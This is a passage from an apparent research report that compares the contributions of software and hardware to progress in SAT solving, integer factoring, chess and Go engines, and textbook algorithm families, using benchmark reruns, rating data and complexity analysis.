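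The correction mainly changes how much old solvers gained from new hardware. With checked answers, the new machine raised their average success rate from 21% to 45%, a gain of about 25 percentage points instead of 14. Grasp had solved almost as many instances on the old machine (73) as on the new one (76). Quick wrong answers may explain this, since a solver can give them as easily on a slow machine as on a fast one.

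### How the order of attribution changes the shares

In the 2020 version, the best result rose from 73 instances with old software and hardware to 195 with both new, a gain of 122. The share of this gain credited to software depends on which is replaced first. Replacing the hardware first raises the count from 73 to 93, and the new software then adds the remaining 102 instances, or 84% of the gain. Replacing the software first raises the count to 106, so software is credited with 33 instances, or 27%, and hardware with the other 89.

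Both answers are valid, as in the earlier example with invented running times. They differ here because many instances needed both the new solver and the new machine. Suppose the old solver takes 60,000 seconds on the old machine to solve an instance, and the new solver and new machine are each ten times faster. Either change alone reduces the time to 6,000 seconds, still far above the 900-second limit, but both together reduce it to 600. Whichever change is counted second gets credit for the whole instance, even though the two speedups are equal.

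An instance that takes 5,000 seconds has the opposite effect. Either change alone brings it down to 500 seconds, so whichever comes first gets the credit. The shares depend on how many instances of each kind the collection contains, and therefore also on the time limit.

With checked answers the order matters less:

| | Total gain | Software's share if hardware comes first | Software's share if software comes first |
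|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 version | 122 | 102 (84%) | 33 (27%) |
| Checked version | 145 | 83 (57%) | 62 (43%) |

In the 2020 version, new hardware alone added 20 solved instances and new software alone added 33. The remaining 69 of the total gain of 122 appeared only when both changed. In the checked version, this remainder is 21 of 145. It might be larger in a bigger collection, because the new solvers on the new machine solved 188 of the 200 instances and had little room to do better.

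Expressing software's contribution as a single share of the gain requires a convention. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. It gives software 55% of the gain in the 2020 version and 50% in the checked one. This treats hardware and software alike but doesn't show how many instances needed both, and any percentage calculated from the four original numbers contains less information than they do.

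### Which instances, and how much memory

Fichte and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for other instances or solvers. They needed problems hard enough for modern solvers but still solvable by old ones. They rejected a collection from 1992 because modern solvers finished nearly all of it within a second, and recent competition sets because some instances were too large for the old machine. The set they chose, which Biere and colleagues call "rather uncommon", consists of instances from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

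The choice of instances may favour the new solvers on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues judged the candidate sets by running Glucose, which later became one of the three new solvers in the experiment. Glucose solved 189 of the 200 instances in the chosen set on a modern machine, so modern software and hardware together were almost certain to do well. The rejected instances were too large to load on the old machine, and including them would have increased the credit for hardware.

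The old machine had 1.5 gigabytes of memory, far more than was usual at the time, because modern operating systems and solvers need at least one gigabyte. Fichte and colleagues limited each run to 512 megabytes, which they considered typical of Intel machines around 2002. Raising the limit to one gigabyte for some solvers made very little difference.

The new solvers were also built for modern machines. MapleSat19 won the main competition in 2019, but it solved only 77 instances on the old machine in the 2020 version, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its data structures and tuning depended on modern hardware. Its poor result counts against software in the comparison, although the old machine may be part of the cause.

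Another test in the 2020 version separates the effect of methods from that of programming skill. It uses several SAT solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. His backtracking solver finished six instances on the old machine and four on the new one, so 20 years of hardware progress gave it no measurable benefit. His clause-learning solver finished 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. But when a preprocessor simplified the formulas first, the backtracking solver finished 45 on the new machine, more than the clause-learning solver did on the old one.

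### Competition winners on one machine

Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who helped develop Grasp, have argued that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough for close to two decades. Biere and colleagues built their SAT Museum partly to refute this. They collected winners of the competitions from 1992 to 2022, repaired the old code, and ran them all on the same 2016 hardware with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The instances came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022.

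Recent winners solved more instances than older winners in all six sets, but newer winners did not always beat older ones. The 2019 winner did best on the instances from 2002, and the 2021 winner beat the 2022 winner on those from 2022. Performance improved little in most years and jumped every three to five years. One jump came around 2006 with preprocessing, and a later one appears in 2016 or 2019, depending on the instances.

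Biere and colleagues acknowledge an interest in the result, because all of them enter or organise the competitions. They also note that developers train their solvers on instances from past competitions. Testing on instances from a wide range of years reduces this problem, since the developers of the 2022 winner could not have seen the 2022 instances and are unlikely to have tuned it for those from 2002.

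For Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), Lars Kotthoff ran the top, median and bottom solvers from each SAT competition from 2016 to 2020 on the 400 instances of the 2020 main track, all on the same hardware. The best solvers barely changed from 2016 to 2018 but improved greatly in 2019 and 2020. The median solver of 2019 was faster than every earlier winner. A comparison that stopped in 2018 would have made it seem that progress had ended.

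The cause of the gain in 2020 is less certain. Kotthoff attributes the success of that year's winner, Kissat, almost entirely to more efficient data structures and algorithms. Biere, who helped develop Kissat, and colleagues write that people usually credit techniques that guide the search, and that an earlier solver had already used them. Kotthoff assigned credit with a version of the Shapley value that accounts for when each solver appeared, and concluded that new techniques and better implementations, both of which count as algorithmic progress in this report, had contributed equally.

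Progress on competition instances does not always carry over to other uses. In many applications, a solver must handle a long series of related formulas instead of a single one. Biere and colleagues cite a study, co-authored by Marques-Silva, that tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 on such a task. The winners did no better than MiniSat, a solver whose first version dates from 2003, except on two families of instances. On another such task, a newer solver beat MiniSat by a large margin.

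### The competitions of 2023 to 2026

Biere's talk *The SAT Museum* (2023) extends the comparison to 25 winners, through 2023. Results from later years come from different machines and instances. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a new version of Kissat won all three categories of the main track in 2024, far ahead of runners-up based on its earlier versions. Researchers at the university develop Kissat, but the competition determined the rankings.

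*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 winner, another descendant of Kissat, solved 327 of 400 instances within 5,000 seconds each. The 2026 winner solved 276 within the same limit, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). This drop doesn't show that solvers got worse, because the organisers chose new instances and changed machines in both years. In 2025 they also cut the available memory from 128 gigabytes to 30, and several runs crashed. For 2026, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists another type of processor and a memory limit of 32 gigabytes.

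The modern rules prevent the kind of error that affected the 2020 time-leap results. A solver that declares a formula unsatisfiable must produce a proof, and the answer counts only if a separate program verifies the proof in time. According to Codel and colleagues, a solver that gives an incorrect solution is disqualified. Solvers from around 2000 cannot produce such proofs, so researchers who rerun them have to compare the answers with those of other solvers.

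The 2026 results also give an idea of how much extra hardware helps within a single year. The solver Mallob solved 300 instances on 32 cores within 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores within 200 seconds each. If all tracks used the same instances, as KIT's comparison suggests, 6.4 times the processor time of the main track yielded 24 more solutions, although with a different program. A further fivefold increase yielded only one more. The extra cores mostly produced answers sooner, which matters to users but barely affects the number of instances solved.

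### Factoring records

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, and some widely used encryption depends on this difficulty. The leading methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a number with hundreds of digits, a computer must combine the results of an enormous number of smaller calculations to find a useful pair of squares.

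According to Grace, the largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or by about 5.5 digits a year. Many of the records came from a public challenge that ran from 1991 to 2007. The challenge seems to have set no limit on computing time, and the processor time used to set a record rose by a factor of about 10,000 after 1990. Grace measures this time in years on a processor of fixed speed, with a rough conversion for the older records, so the increase reflects faster processors, more processors and longer runs.

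A record alone therefore cannot show how much algorithms improved, because a team can factor a longer number by using a better method, faster machines, more machines or more time. In the SAT experiment, Fichte and colleagues could hold the time limit fixed and change the software and the machine separately. Each factoring record reflects only one combination of method, machine and effort, and all three usually changed between records.

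Grace suggests comparing the growth in processor time with the growth one would expect from the longer numbers, but she found it difficult to choose a reasonable expectation. The quadratic sieve, the leading method around 1990, offers a rough one. Its work on a number *n* grows approximately as

```
e^√(ln n × ln ln n)
```

At a growth rate of 5.5 digits a year, a 222-digit record implies a 112-digit record 20 years earlier. By this formula, factoring the longer number takes about 120 million times as much work. Processor time rose only 10,000-fold, so better methods must have reduced the work by a factor of about 12,000. On this estimate, algorithms and additional computation contributed about equally.

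The estimate is fragile because the formula ignores details that affect real running times, and because the result again depends on whether hardware or algorithms are credited first. Most of the later records used the number field sieve, which overtakes the quadratic sieve at somewhat over 100 digits, and its advantage grows with the length of the number. With only the computing power of 1990, switching methods would have extended the record very little. The 12,000-fold saving applies only at a size that nobody could have attempted without far more computing power.

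The records have grown more slowly since Grace's series. Researchers factored a 232-digit number, RSA-768, in December 2009 and a 250-digit number, RSA-250, in February 2020. That is an increase of 18 digits in about ten years, a third of the earlier rate. Algorithmic progress may have slowed, but the RSA Factoring Challenge had also ended by then, and teams may have spent less on breaking records.

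## Chess and Go programs

Computer chess has a record of more than sixty years, and the rules of the game fixed the goal before anyone wrote a program. Programs play against a clock, so developers can't get a better result simply by letting them run longer, as a factoring team can. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. However, chess results are given in rating points instead of running times, and converting points to computation is difficult.

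### From rating points to computation

The Elo scale turns the difference *d* between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))
```

A player should score 64% against an opponent rated 100 points lower, 76% against one rated 200 points lower, and 91% against one rated 400 points lower. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Each rating list sets its own zero, so comparing ratings from different lists is risky.

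A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions at the end. The number of positions multiplies with each extra level. Grace cites a 1991 estimate that a program needs to be about six times as fast to look one level deeper. In tests in the 1970s, an extra level added about 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 77 points for each doubling of speed. Above 2,000 points, each extra level added less.

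If a doubling of speed adds *p* points, a lead of *d* points is equivalent to a speedup factor of 2 to the power *d*/*p*. A 300-point improvement in software is equivalent to a speedup factor of 8 if *p* is 100, 64 if *p* is 50, and 1,024 if *p* is 30. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to errors in *p*.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured *p* for Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016. Stockfish played against a copy of itself that had half as much thinking time, and Hippke repeated the test for twelve successive halvings. Here are the results in groups of four:

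| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

The results for single steps are noisy. One halving in the middle of the range lowered the rating by 35 points, the next by 108 and the one after that by 67. Hippke began with only 100 games per step, so chance could shift a result by about 45 points. The figure of 24 is therefore uncertain, but a similar test of an older program, Houdini 3, shows the same decline more smoothly. Its gain per doubling fell from about 300 points at 4,000 positions per move to 79 at 4 million.

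Other tests of Stockfish give different values. *SMP SF Formula*, a forum thread, quotes results from the developers' documentation for a version that did not yet use neural networks. Eight times the thinking time added 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Using eight processor cores instead of one added only 179 points, about as much as making a single core 5.5 times as fast. Later data in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) imply about 130 points per doubling in games that give each side little more than ten seconds. In longer games, the same small speedup adds about a third less.

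One reason for the decline is that strong programs draw most of their games against near-equals, and a draw does not separate their ratings. In another forum thread, *Doubling of time control*, a contributor extrapolated that extra time would add nothing once a program reached about 3,700 or 3,800 points, because every game against itself would end in a draw.

### Fifty points a year

Grace estimates that chess programs gained around 50 points a year over the four decades to 2013, and she attributes roughly half of that to hardware. L. Stephen Coles calculated a slightly lower rate of about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found 37.6 a year from 1957 to 2019. All three figures combine hardware and software gains, because newer programs usually ran on newer machines.

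Chess programs improved fairly steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list from 1984 to 2018 and found only one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of normal progress.

On SSDF's list, that jump accounts for all of the progress between 2007 and 2012. SSDF had just moved some programs to machines with twice the clock frequency, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, which could explain the jump, but a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also recorded large jumps around then, although neither had changed its machines, so hardware may not fully explain the jump on SSDF's list.

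Grace reconciles the lists by noting that the average program on SSDF's list gained 120 points from the change of machine, roughly the amount by which SSDF's jump exceeded the jumps on the other lists. The new hardware and the new program therefore each brought a large gain. SSDF's jump combines the two, so a reader with only that list could have credited all of it to either one.

Grace also used the 120 points to estimate the value of processor speed. Comparisons between versions of Rybka suggest that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that a 64-bit system adds about 30. By her reckoning, this leaves at most 30 points for the doubling of speed. A rule of thumb from chess forums puts the value of a speed doubling at 60. The choice matters a great deal for hardware's share of a 50-point annual gain:

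| | Speed doubles every two years | Speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| **30 points per doubling** | 15 points a year (30%) | 20 points a year (40%) |
| **60 points per doubling** | 30 points a year (60%) | 40 points a year (80%) |

Grace's figure of "approximately half" lies near the middle of this table. A comparison on fixed hardware suggests a lower share. With the same number of processors, the leading program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Software alone thus added an average of about 37 points a year, although nearly all of the gain came in the 2008 jump.

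However, the 1991 book that Grace cites for the effect of speed attributes 200 points to each extra level of search that hardware made possible between 1978 and 1989, which would mean that software contributed almost nothing. Grace finds this implausible because the best programs were already above 2,000 points for most of the period, and an extra level adds less in that range.

### Two matches between old and new programs

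A program designed for a fast machine may use methods that hardly help on a slow one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, therefore divided chess progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To separate them, Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a careful version of two matches:

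- **On old hardware:** run the old program on the machine of its day, and find how little computation the new program needs to beat it.
- **On new hardware:** run the new program on the machine of its day, and find how much computation the old program needs to beat it.

The match on old hardware measures how much software improved at the task the old developers were working on. If later developers stopped trying to improve play on slow machines, the match understates the improvement that was possible. The match on new hardware also includes gains from adapting the new program to plentiful computation. Christiano expected the usual measures of software progress to lie between the two results.

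Christiano suggested Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, as the old program and a recent version of Stockfish as the new one. Both should have the same amount of memory in the match on old hardware. Neither should use stored knowledge that took more computation to produce than the old developers could have used.

Hippke had already run a version of the old-hardware match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports that Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on an ordinary PC from 1994. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke later measured Stockfish's speed on old processors more directly and revised the date of the PC it would have needed from 1994 to 1997. Actual PC programs reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so the better software gave the same gain as roughly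 ten years of hardware progress.

Hippke's graphs provide an estimated answer to Christiano's question for Fritz. A team using Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation, and a team using modern hardware could have won it for far less than a thousandth of the cost.

Both factors agree reasonably well with Hippke's other data. The same Stockfish program examined 6,200 positions a second on a 1995 Pentium and 71.5 million on a 2021 desktop processor, so hardware became about 11,500 times as fast. For software, Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) rates Rebel 6, another strong 1990s program, at 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 reaches that rating with about 16,000 positions per move. It could examine about 1.3 million on the same Pentium at three minutes a move, so it would need only about an eightieth of that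 time. This check is rough because the two ratings come from different lists.

For play at the level of 1995, software improved by a factor of 50 from 1995 to 2016, or a doubling every 3.7 years. Hardware improved by a factor of 11,500 over 26 years, or a doubling every 1.9 years, partly because the newer processor has 16 cores. At that level of play, software therefore progressed about half as fast as Moore's law.

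Choosing Deep Blue as the old program would have raised the software factor from 50 to more than 400,000. Thompson and colleagues give Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, while Stockfish 8 needs about 80,000 positions to reach Kasparov's level. Much of the increase is an artefact of the comparison, because Deep Blue's chips examined simple positions extremely fast, Stockfish does a different kind of work at each position, and human ratings do not exactly match those on computer lists.

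Chess may also be a selected example in another way. One commenter on Christiano's question argued that an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress, because a problem solved by one breakthrough leaves no long record. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that evidence from several fields is better than none.

### Why the ranking reverses at modern strength

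Hippke ran Rebel 6 against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large for the match to measure. The programs were 1,129 points apart on their rating list, and Hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games at that gap.

An old program cannot make up such a gap just by running faster, because each doubling adds fewer points than the last. Here is an example with invented ratings, in which the new machine is 4,096 times as fast as the old one:

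| Computation per move (old machine = 1) | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 2,900 |
| 64 | 2,700 | 3,200 |
| 4,096 | 2,850 | 3,400 |
| 262,144 | 2,900 | 3,450 |

To play at 2,400 points, the new program needs 64 times less computation than the old one. The new machine provides 4,096 times as much computation as the old machine, so hardware contributed more than software at this level. To play at 3,400 points, the new program needs the full power of the new machine. Even with 64 times that much computation, the old program reaches only 2,900 points, and further doublings add almost nothing. The software factor at 3,400 points is therefore enormous, and may be infinite because the old program may never reach that level, while the hardware factor is still 4,096.

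The new program's lead in rating is nearly constant in this example, between 500 and 550 points. The software factor grows sharply because the old program's curve flattens, so the same lead corresponds to more and more computation. The same two programs therefore give different factors at different levels of play. The smaller factor applies to matching the play of 1995 with the least computation. The old program could not match the play of today with any amount of computation.

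Hippke could compare recent engines directly because the gap between them was smaller. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast over the same eight years. Software effectiveness therefore doubled every 1.6 years and hardware speed every 2.7 years, so algorithms outpaced Moore's two-year doubling in this match.

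Hippke also expressed the result in rating points. Eight times the computation added 189 points to Stockfish 3. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, but 30% of the 631 points that the Stockfish developers measured by playing versions against each other. Hippke concluded that computation explains 30% to 50% of the progress.

The upper figure seems more plausible. Three doublings closed 189 points of the gap, and Hippke found that two more closed the rest. Those two would have had to add 190 points on the CCRL list, already more per doubling than the first three, and 442 on the developers' scale. The match is also limited, because Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer ones would give the same answer.

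Stored knowledge probably matters much less than the search itself. Hippke estimates that the largest endgame tables, which take up 140 terabytes and list the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, add about 50 points. *Useful data*, a copy of Stockfish's test results, shows gains of only 10 to 20 points for tables with up to six pieces. Memory for storing positions during a game adds only a few points to Stockfish's rating.

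Whether adaptation counts as hardware or software progress depends partly on definition. A contributor to the forum thread *The future of computer chess* proposed that an improvement that does not fit in the 64 kilobytes of a 1980s chess computer may be hardware progress. The contributor added that, by the same reasoning, the programmers of the 1980s had an unfair advantage over Alan Turing, and there had been no software progress since 1948.

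### Neural networks in chess programs

In August 2020 the Stockfish team added a small neural network that evaluates positions. The program still looks ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect its choice, but it can score each position with the network instead of with formulas written by programmers. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation.

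Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was 168 points stronger than its predecessor in short games, 105 in long ones and 90 in very long ones, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026). Software improvements, like extra speed, seem to add less strength in longer games. From Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the gains averaged 42 points a year in short games and about 25 in the longer ones.

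Developers' figures are usually higher than those in the index. The Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, while the index lists 31, 10 and 27 for the three lengths of game. For version 19, released later in 2026, the team reports up to 44 points over version 18. Matches between closely related programs tend to exaggerate differences, as with the 631 and 379 points for Stockfish 3 and 13.

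The Stockfish team also announced that users who upgraded from version 14 to version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. Version 17 appeared a little over three years after version 14, so this implies a doubling in speed about every 15 months. On the Computer Chess Index, the improvement in long games is 61 points. That would equal a speedup of only 1.8 times at 73 points per doubling, but nearly six times at Hippke's 24 points per doubling. The announced speedup may therefore be right for long analysis on a fast machine but greatly overstate the gain for quick games.

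None of these figures include the computation used to train the network. Stockfish 19's network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all evaluated by a stronger network from another program, Leela Chess Zero. Rating lists account only for computation during a game, so gains that took enormous computation in training appear as pure software progress. This is why Christiano preferred to compare older programs with a version of Stockfish from before August 2020. A commenter added that the version with a network needs more memory than a 1997 PC had.

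Leela relies on a larger network and normally runs on a graphics processor. It loses more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow machines without one. Hippke estimates that Leela would reach about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 would reach the same rating with half the computation.

### Go: from one stone a year to AlphaGo

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player places before the game to make it even. Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year for the three decades before 2013, but unevenly. In a series of matches against strong teenage players, which ended in 2000, the smallest handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during another three years.

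Doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points to a mid-strength Go program and less to stronger ones. A mid-strength program therefore had about a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power. If we count a stone as 100 points, as European Go ratings roughly do, and assume that computing power doubled every two years, hardware accounts for half of the annual gain of one stone, the same share that Grace found.

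That share would be too low if Go programmers also moved to larger machines. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs grew by 95% a year from 1990, which is nearly one doubling a year. At 100 points per doubling, that growth would account for almost the entire trend. But their growth rate includes AlphaGo and other expensive projects after 2013, so it probably exaggerates the increase during the period Grace studied.

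Looking ahead was much less effective in Go than in chess because the number of possible moves is far larger and programmers struggled to write formulas for judging who was winning. From 2006, programs used Monte Carlo tree search. In the basic form of this method, the program plays a position out to the end with random moves, records who wins, and repeats this thousands of times. As results accumulate, it runs more playouts from the moves that have won most often and gradually builds a tree of the promising lines.

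The new method soon brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board. According to Grace's evidence, it sustained the earlier trend without accelerating it much. Programs gained about a stone a year on a Go server between 2007 and 2012, and only slightly less in the handicap matches of the 1990s. The method also made large machines more useful, because a program can run many playouts at once. In 2008, MoGo's developers ran their program on supercomputers.

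Deep learning sped up progress beyond the earlier trend. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions within a tree search. It beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues give its successor, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,135, which is 1,335 points above the best human player's 3,800. At 100 points a year, gaining those 1,335 points would have taken more than 13 years.

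AlphaGo also used far more hardware than earlier programs. Thompson and colleagues list 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics processors and 48 chips designed for neural networks. They estimate that this hardware had at least 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, with about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better. The exact configuration is unknown, and they treat very different kinds of chip as equivalent.

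Even so, computation during the game cannot explain the whole leap. A commenter on Christiano's question pointed to KataGo, a later program with a neural network. It plays at a strong amateur level (5 dan) while running on a single processor core and examining only one line per move. According to the commenter, older programs could not reach that level on large clusters. Measured by computation per move, this is an enormous gain in software. But the commenter credited hardware, because the search methods were old and what had changed was that people could afford to train large networks. Whether the gain is attributed to software or hardware depends on whether the computation used for training is counted.

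### Computing power and performance in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso did not rerun old programs. For chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, they collected past results together with the computing power behind them. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope shows how much performance rises when computing power grows tenfold. The share of variation explained, called R², shows how closely the results follow the line:

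| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather (forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead) | 18–22 per forecast length | Error smaller by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

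Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of all improvement in these fields, but some of the evidence is thin. They read about 200 papers on protein folding and found only five with usable data on computing power. For oil, they planned to study four companies but excluded ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%, leaving only BP. They also removed a trend over time to account for the easiest oil fields having already gone, so the 85% for BP covers only the remaining variation.

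A more general objection is that software improved over the same years as hardware. Suppose that chess ratings rise by 40 points a year, 20 from faster machines and 20 from better programs, while computing power grows tenfold every seven years. Ratings plotted against the logarithm of computing power then form a straight line, and computing power "explains" 100% of the variation. The slope is 280 points per tenfold increase, although a tenfold faster machine alone would add only 140, because the slope also includes the gains from better programs.

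The effect of computing power on weather forecasting is also hard to isolate. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast in the United States fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while computing power at the national forecasting agency grew enormously. But satellites, weather stations and mathematical models also improved in those years, and the regression has no separate measure of any of them.

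Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation with evidence from outside the regressions. Engineers in these fields test whether more computing power helps before they buy new machines. Forecasters, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether doubling the computing power would improve the forecast. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which they would hardly have done without expecting a benefit. These arguments show that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues say that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. Christiano wanted to measure this adaptation separately.

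The chess slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power equals 73 points per doubling, the same as in the test that gave an earlier Stockfish eight times as long to think. Deep Blue's developers had expected about 200 points per tenfold increase. If 242 is right for the whole period, growth in computing power would explain about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. Grace's estimate from the 2008 change of machines allows at most 30 points per doubling, and at that rate computing power would explain only 14 of them. Hippke's results suggest that no single value holds for the whole period, because speed adds far more points to weak play than to strong play.

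The measure of computing power in chess is the number of positions a program examines per second, which depends partly on software. More efficient code raises that number on the same machine, and the regression then treats the improvement as a gain in computing power.

In Go, computing power explains only 49% of the variation in strength between programs (R²), partly because programs of similar strength ran on very different machines. This is not the share of progress that came from computing power. Multiplying the slope by the annual growth in computing power since 1990 gives about 71 points a year, or 85% of the 84 points a year that Go programs gained on average. Both percentages attribute to hardware any gains from software that improved at the same time.

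## A survey of textbook algorithms

Grace examined six fields, and Thompson, Ge and Manso examined five. Neither sample is large enough to show how algorithms improve in general. To test PCAST's claim against broader evidence, Sherry and Thompson traced the history of 113 problems that textbooks treat as important. They compared the asymptotic complexity of old and new algorithms, a theoretical measure of how many steps each needs, rather than rerunning programs.

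### How work grows with problem size

Asymptotic complexity describes how fast an algorithm's work grows as its input gets larger. Suppose a simple method needs ½(n² + n) steps to sort n file names. For 1,000 names, that is 500,500 steps, nearly all of which come from the n² term. Computer scientists therefore drop the smaller n term. They also drop the constant factor of ½ and write O(n²). Formally, an algorithm is O(n²) if there is a constant *C* such that it never needs more than *C* × n² steps once n is large enough.

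Merge sort is a better method. It splits the list in half repeatedly until only single items remain, then merges the pieces back together in order. This takes about log₂ n rounds of merging with about n steps each, or n log₂ n steps in total. The gain over n² depends on the length of the list:

| Items | n² steps | n log₂ n steps | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
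| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 quintillion | 30 billion | 33 million |

At a billion steps per second, both methods sort 1,000 items in a thousandth of a second or less. For a billion items, the first takes about 32 years and the second about 30 seconds.

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, the draft of Sherry and Thompson's paper, puts hardware progress since 1978 at about 50,000-fold. Replacing an n² sorting algorithm with an n log n one gives the same gain at a million items, and a larger gain than hardware only for longer lists. Even at a million items, the better algorithm is more useful to someone with more data. In the time the old machine takes to sort a million items with the n² algorithm, a machine 50,000 times as fast could use that algorithm to sort a list 224 times as long. The old machine running merge sort could sort one about 29,000 times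 as long, if the list fitted in memory.

The Poisson equation, which engineers solve to find quantities such as the electric potential inside a block of material, has a similar crossover. They divide the block into a grid of small cells. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, better methods cut the work from roughly the seventh power of the grid's width to the third power. On a grid 64 cells wide, this is a gain of 64⁴, or about 16 million. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) notes that transistor density grew by the same factor over an equivalent period, and that the gain from algorithms is larger on any finer grid. The algorithmic gain is 16 times smaller than the hardware gain on a grid 32 cells wide and 16 times larger on a grid 128 cells wide.

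The difference is greatest for exponential algorithms. If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra item doubles the work, so a machine 50,000 times as fast can handle only about 16 more items in the same time. A polynomial algorithm, whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of n, can solve large problems that an exponential algorithm could not solve with any realistic improvement in hardware.

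### The 113 families

To choose their problems, Sherry and Thompson looked at courses from 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 areas, including databases, cryptography and robotics. For each area they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families. Merge sort, for example, is one of 18 algorithms in the "comparison sorting" family.

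An algorithm family qualified if at least one textbook and at least one research paper covered it. The second condition removed teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Sherry and Thompson collected 113 families, with about eight algorithms each, from the textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They considered only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer.

An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic complexity of its family, and most new algorithms did not. The survey contains 113 initial algorithms and 163 improvements (276 in total), or 1.44 improvements per family.

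The maximum subarray problem had more improvements than most. The task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −9, 2, the best run is 4, −1, 6, with a sum of 9. Its history is short:

- In 1977 Ulf Grenander posed the problem and gave a brute-force solution, which adds up every possible run from scratch and takes about n³ steps.
- Grenander soon reduced this to n². One way to do so is to keep a running total as each run grows.
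- Within two years, Michael Shamos reached n log n by dividing the list into halves.
- In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps.

Kadane's method reads the list once. At each number, it records the best sum of any run that ends there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the sum recorded just before it. In the example, the sums are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9, 0 and 2, so the answer is 9. For a million numbers, this takes a trillion times fewer steps than brute force. No method can improve on its growth rate, because any method has to read the whole list.

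Such jumps are rare. On average between 1940 and 2019, a family whose best algorithm took n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², and one at n² had a 0.5% chance per year of moving to n. At those rates, the expected wait is about 65 years for the first move and 200 years for the second. Hardware, by contrast, improved fairly steadily.

### From rare steps to a yearly rate

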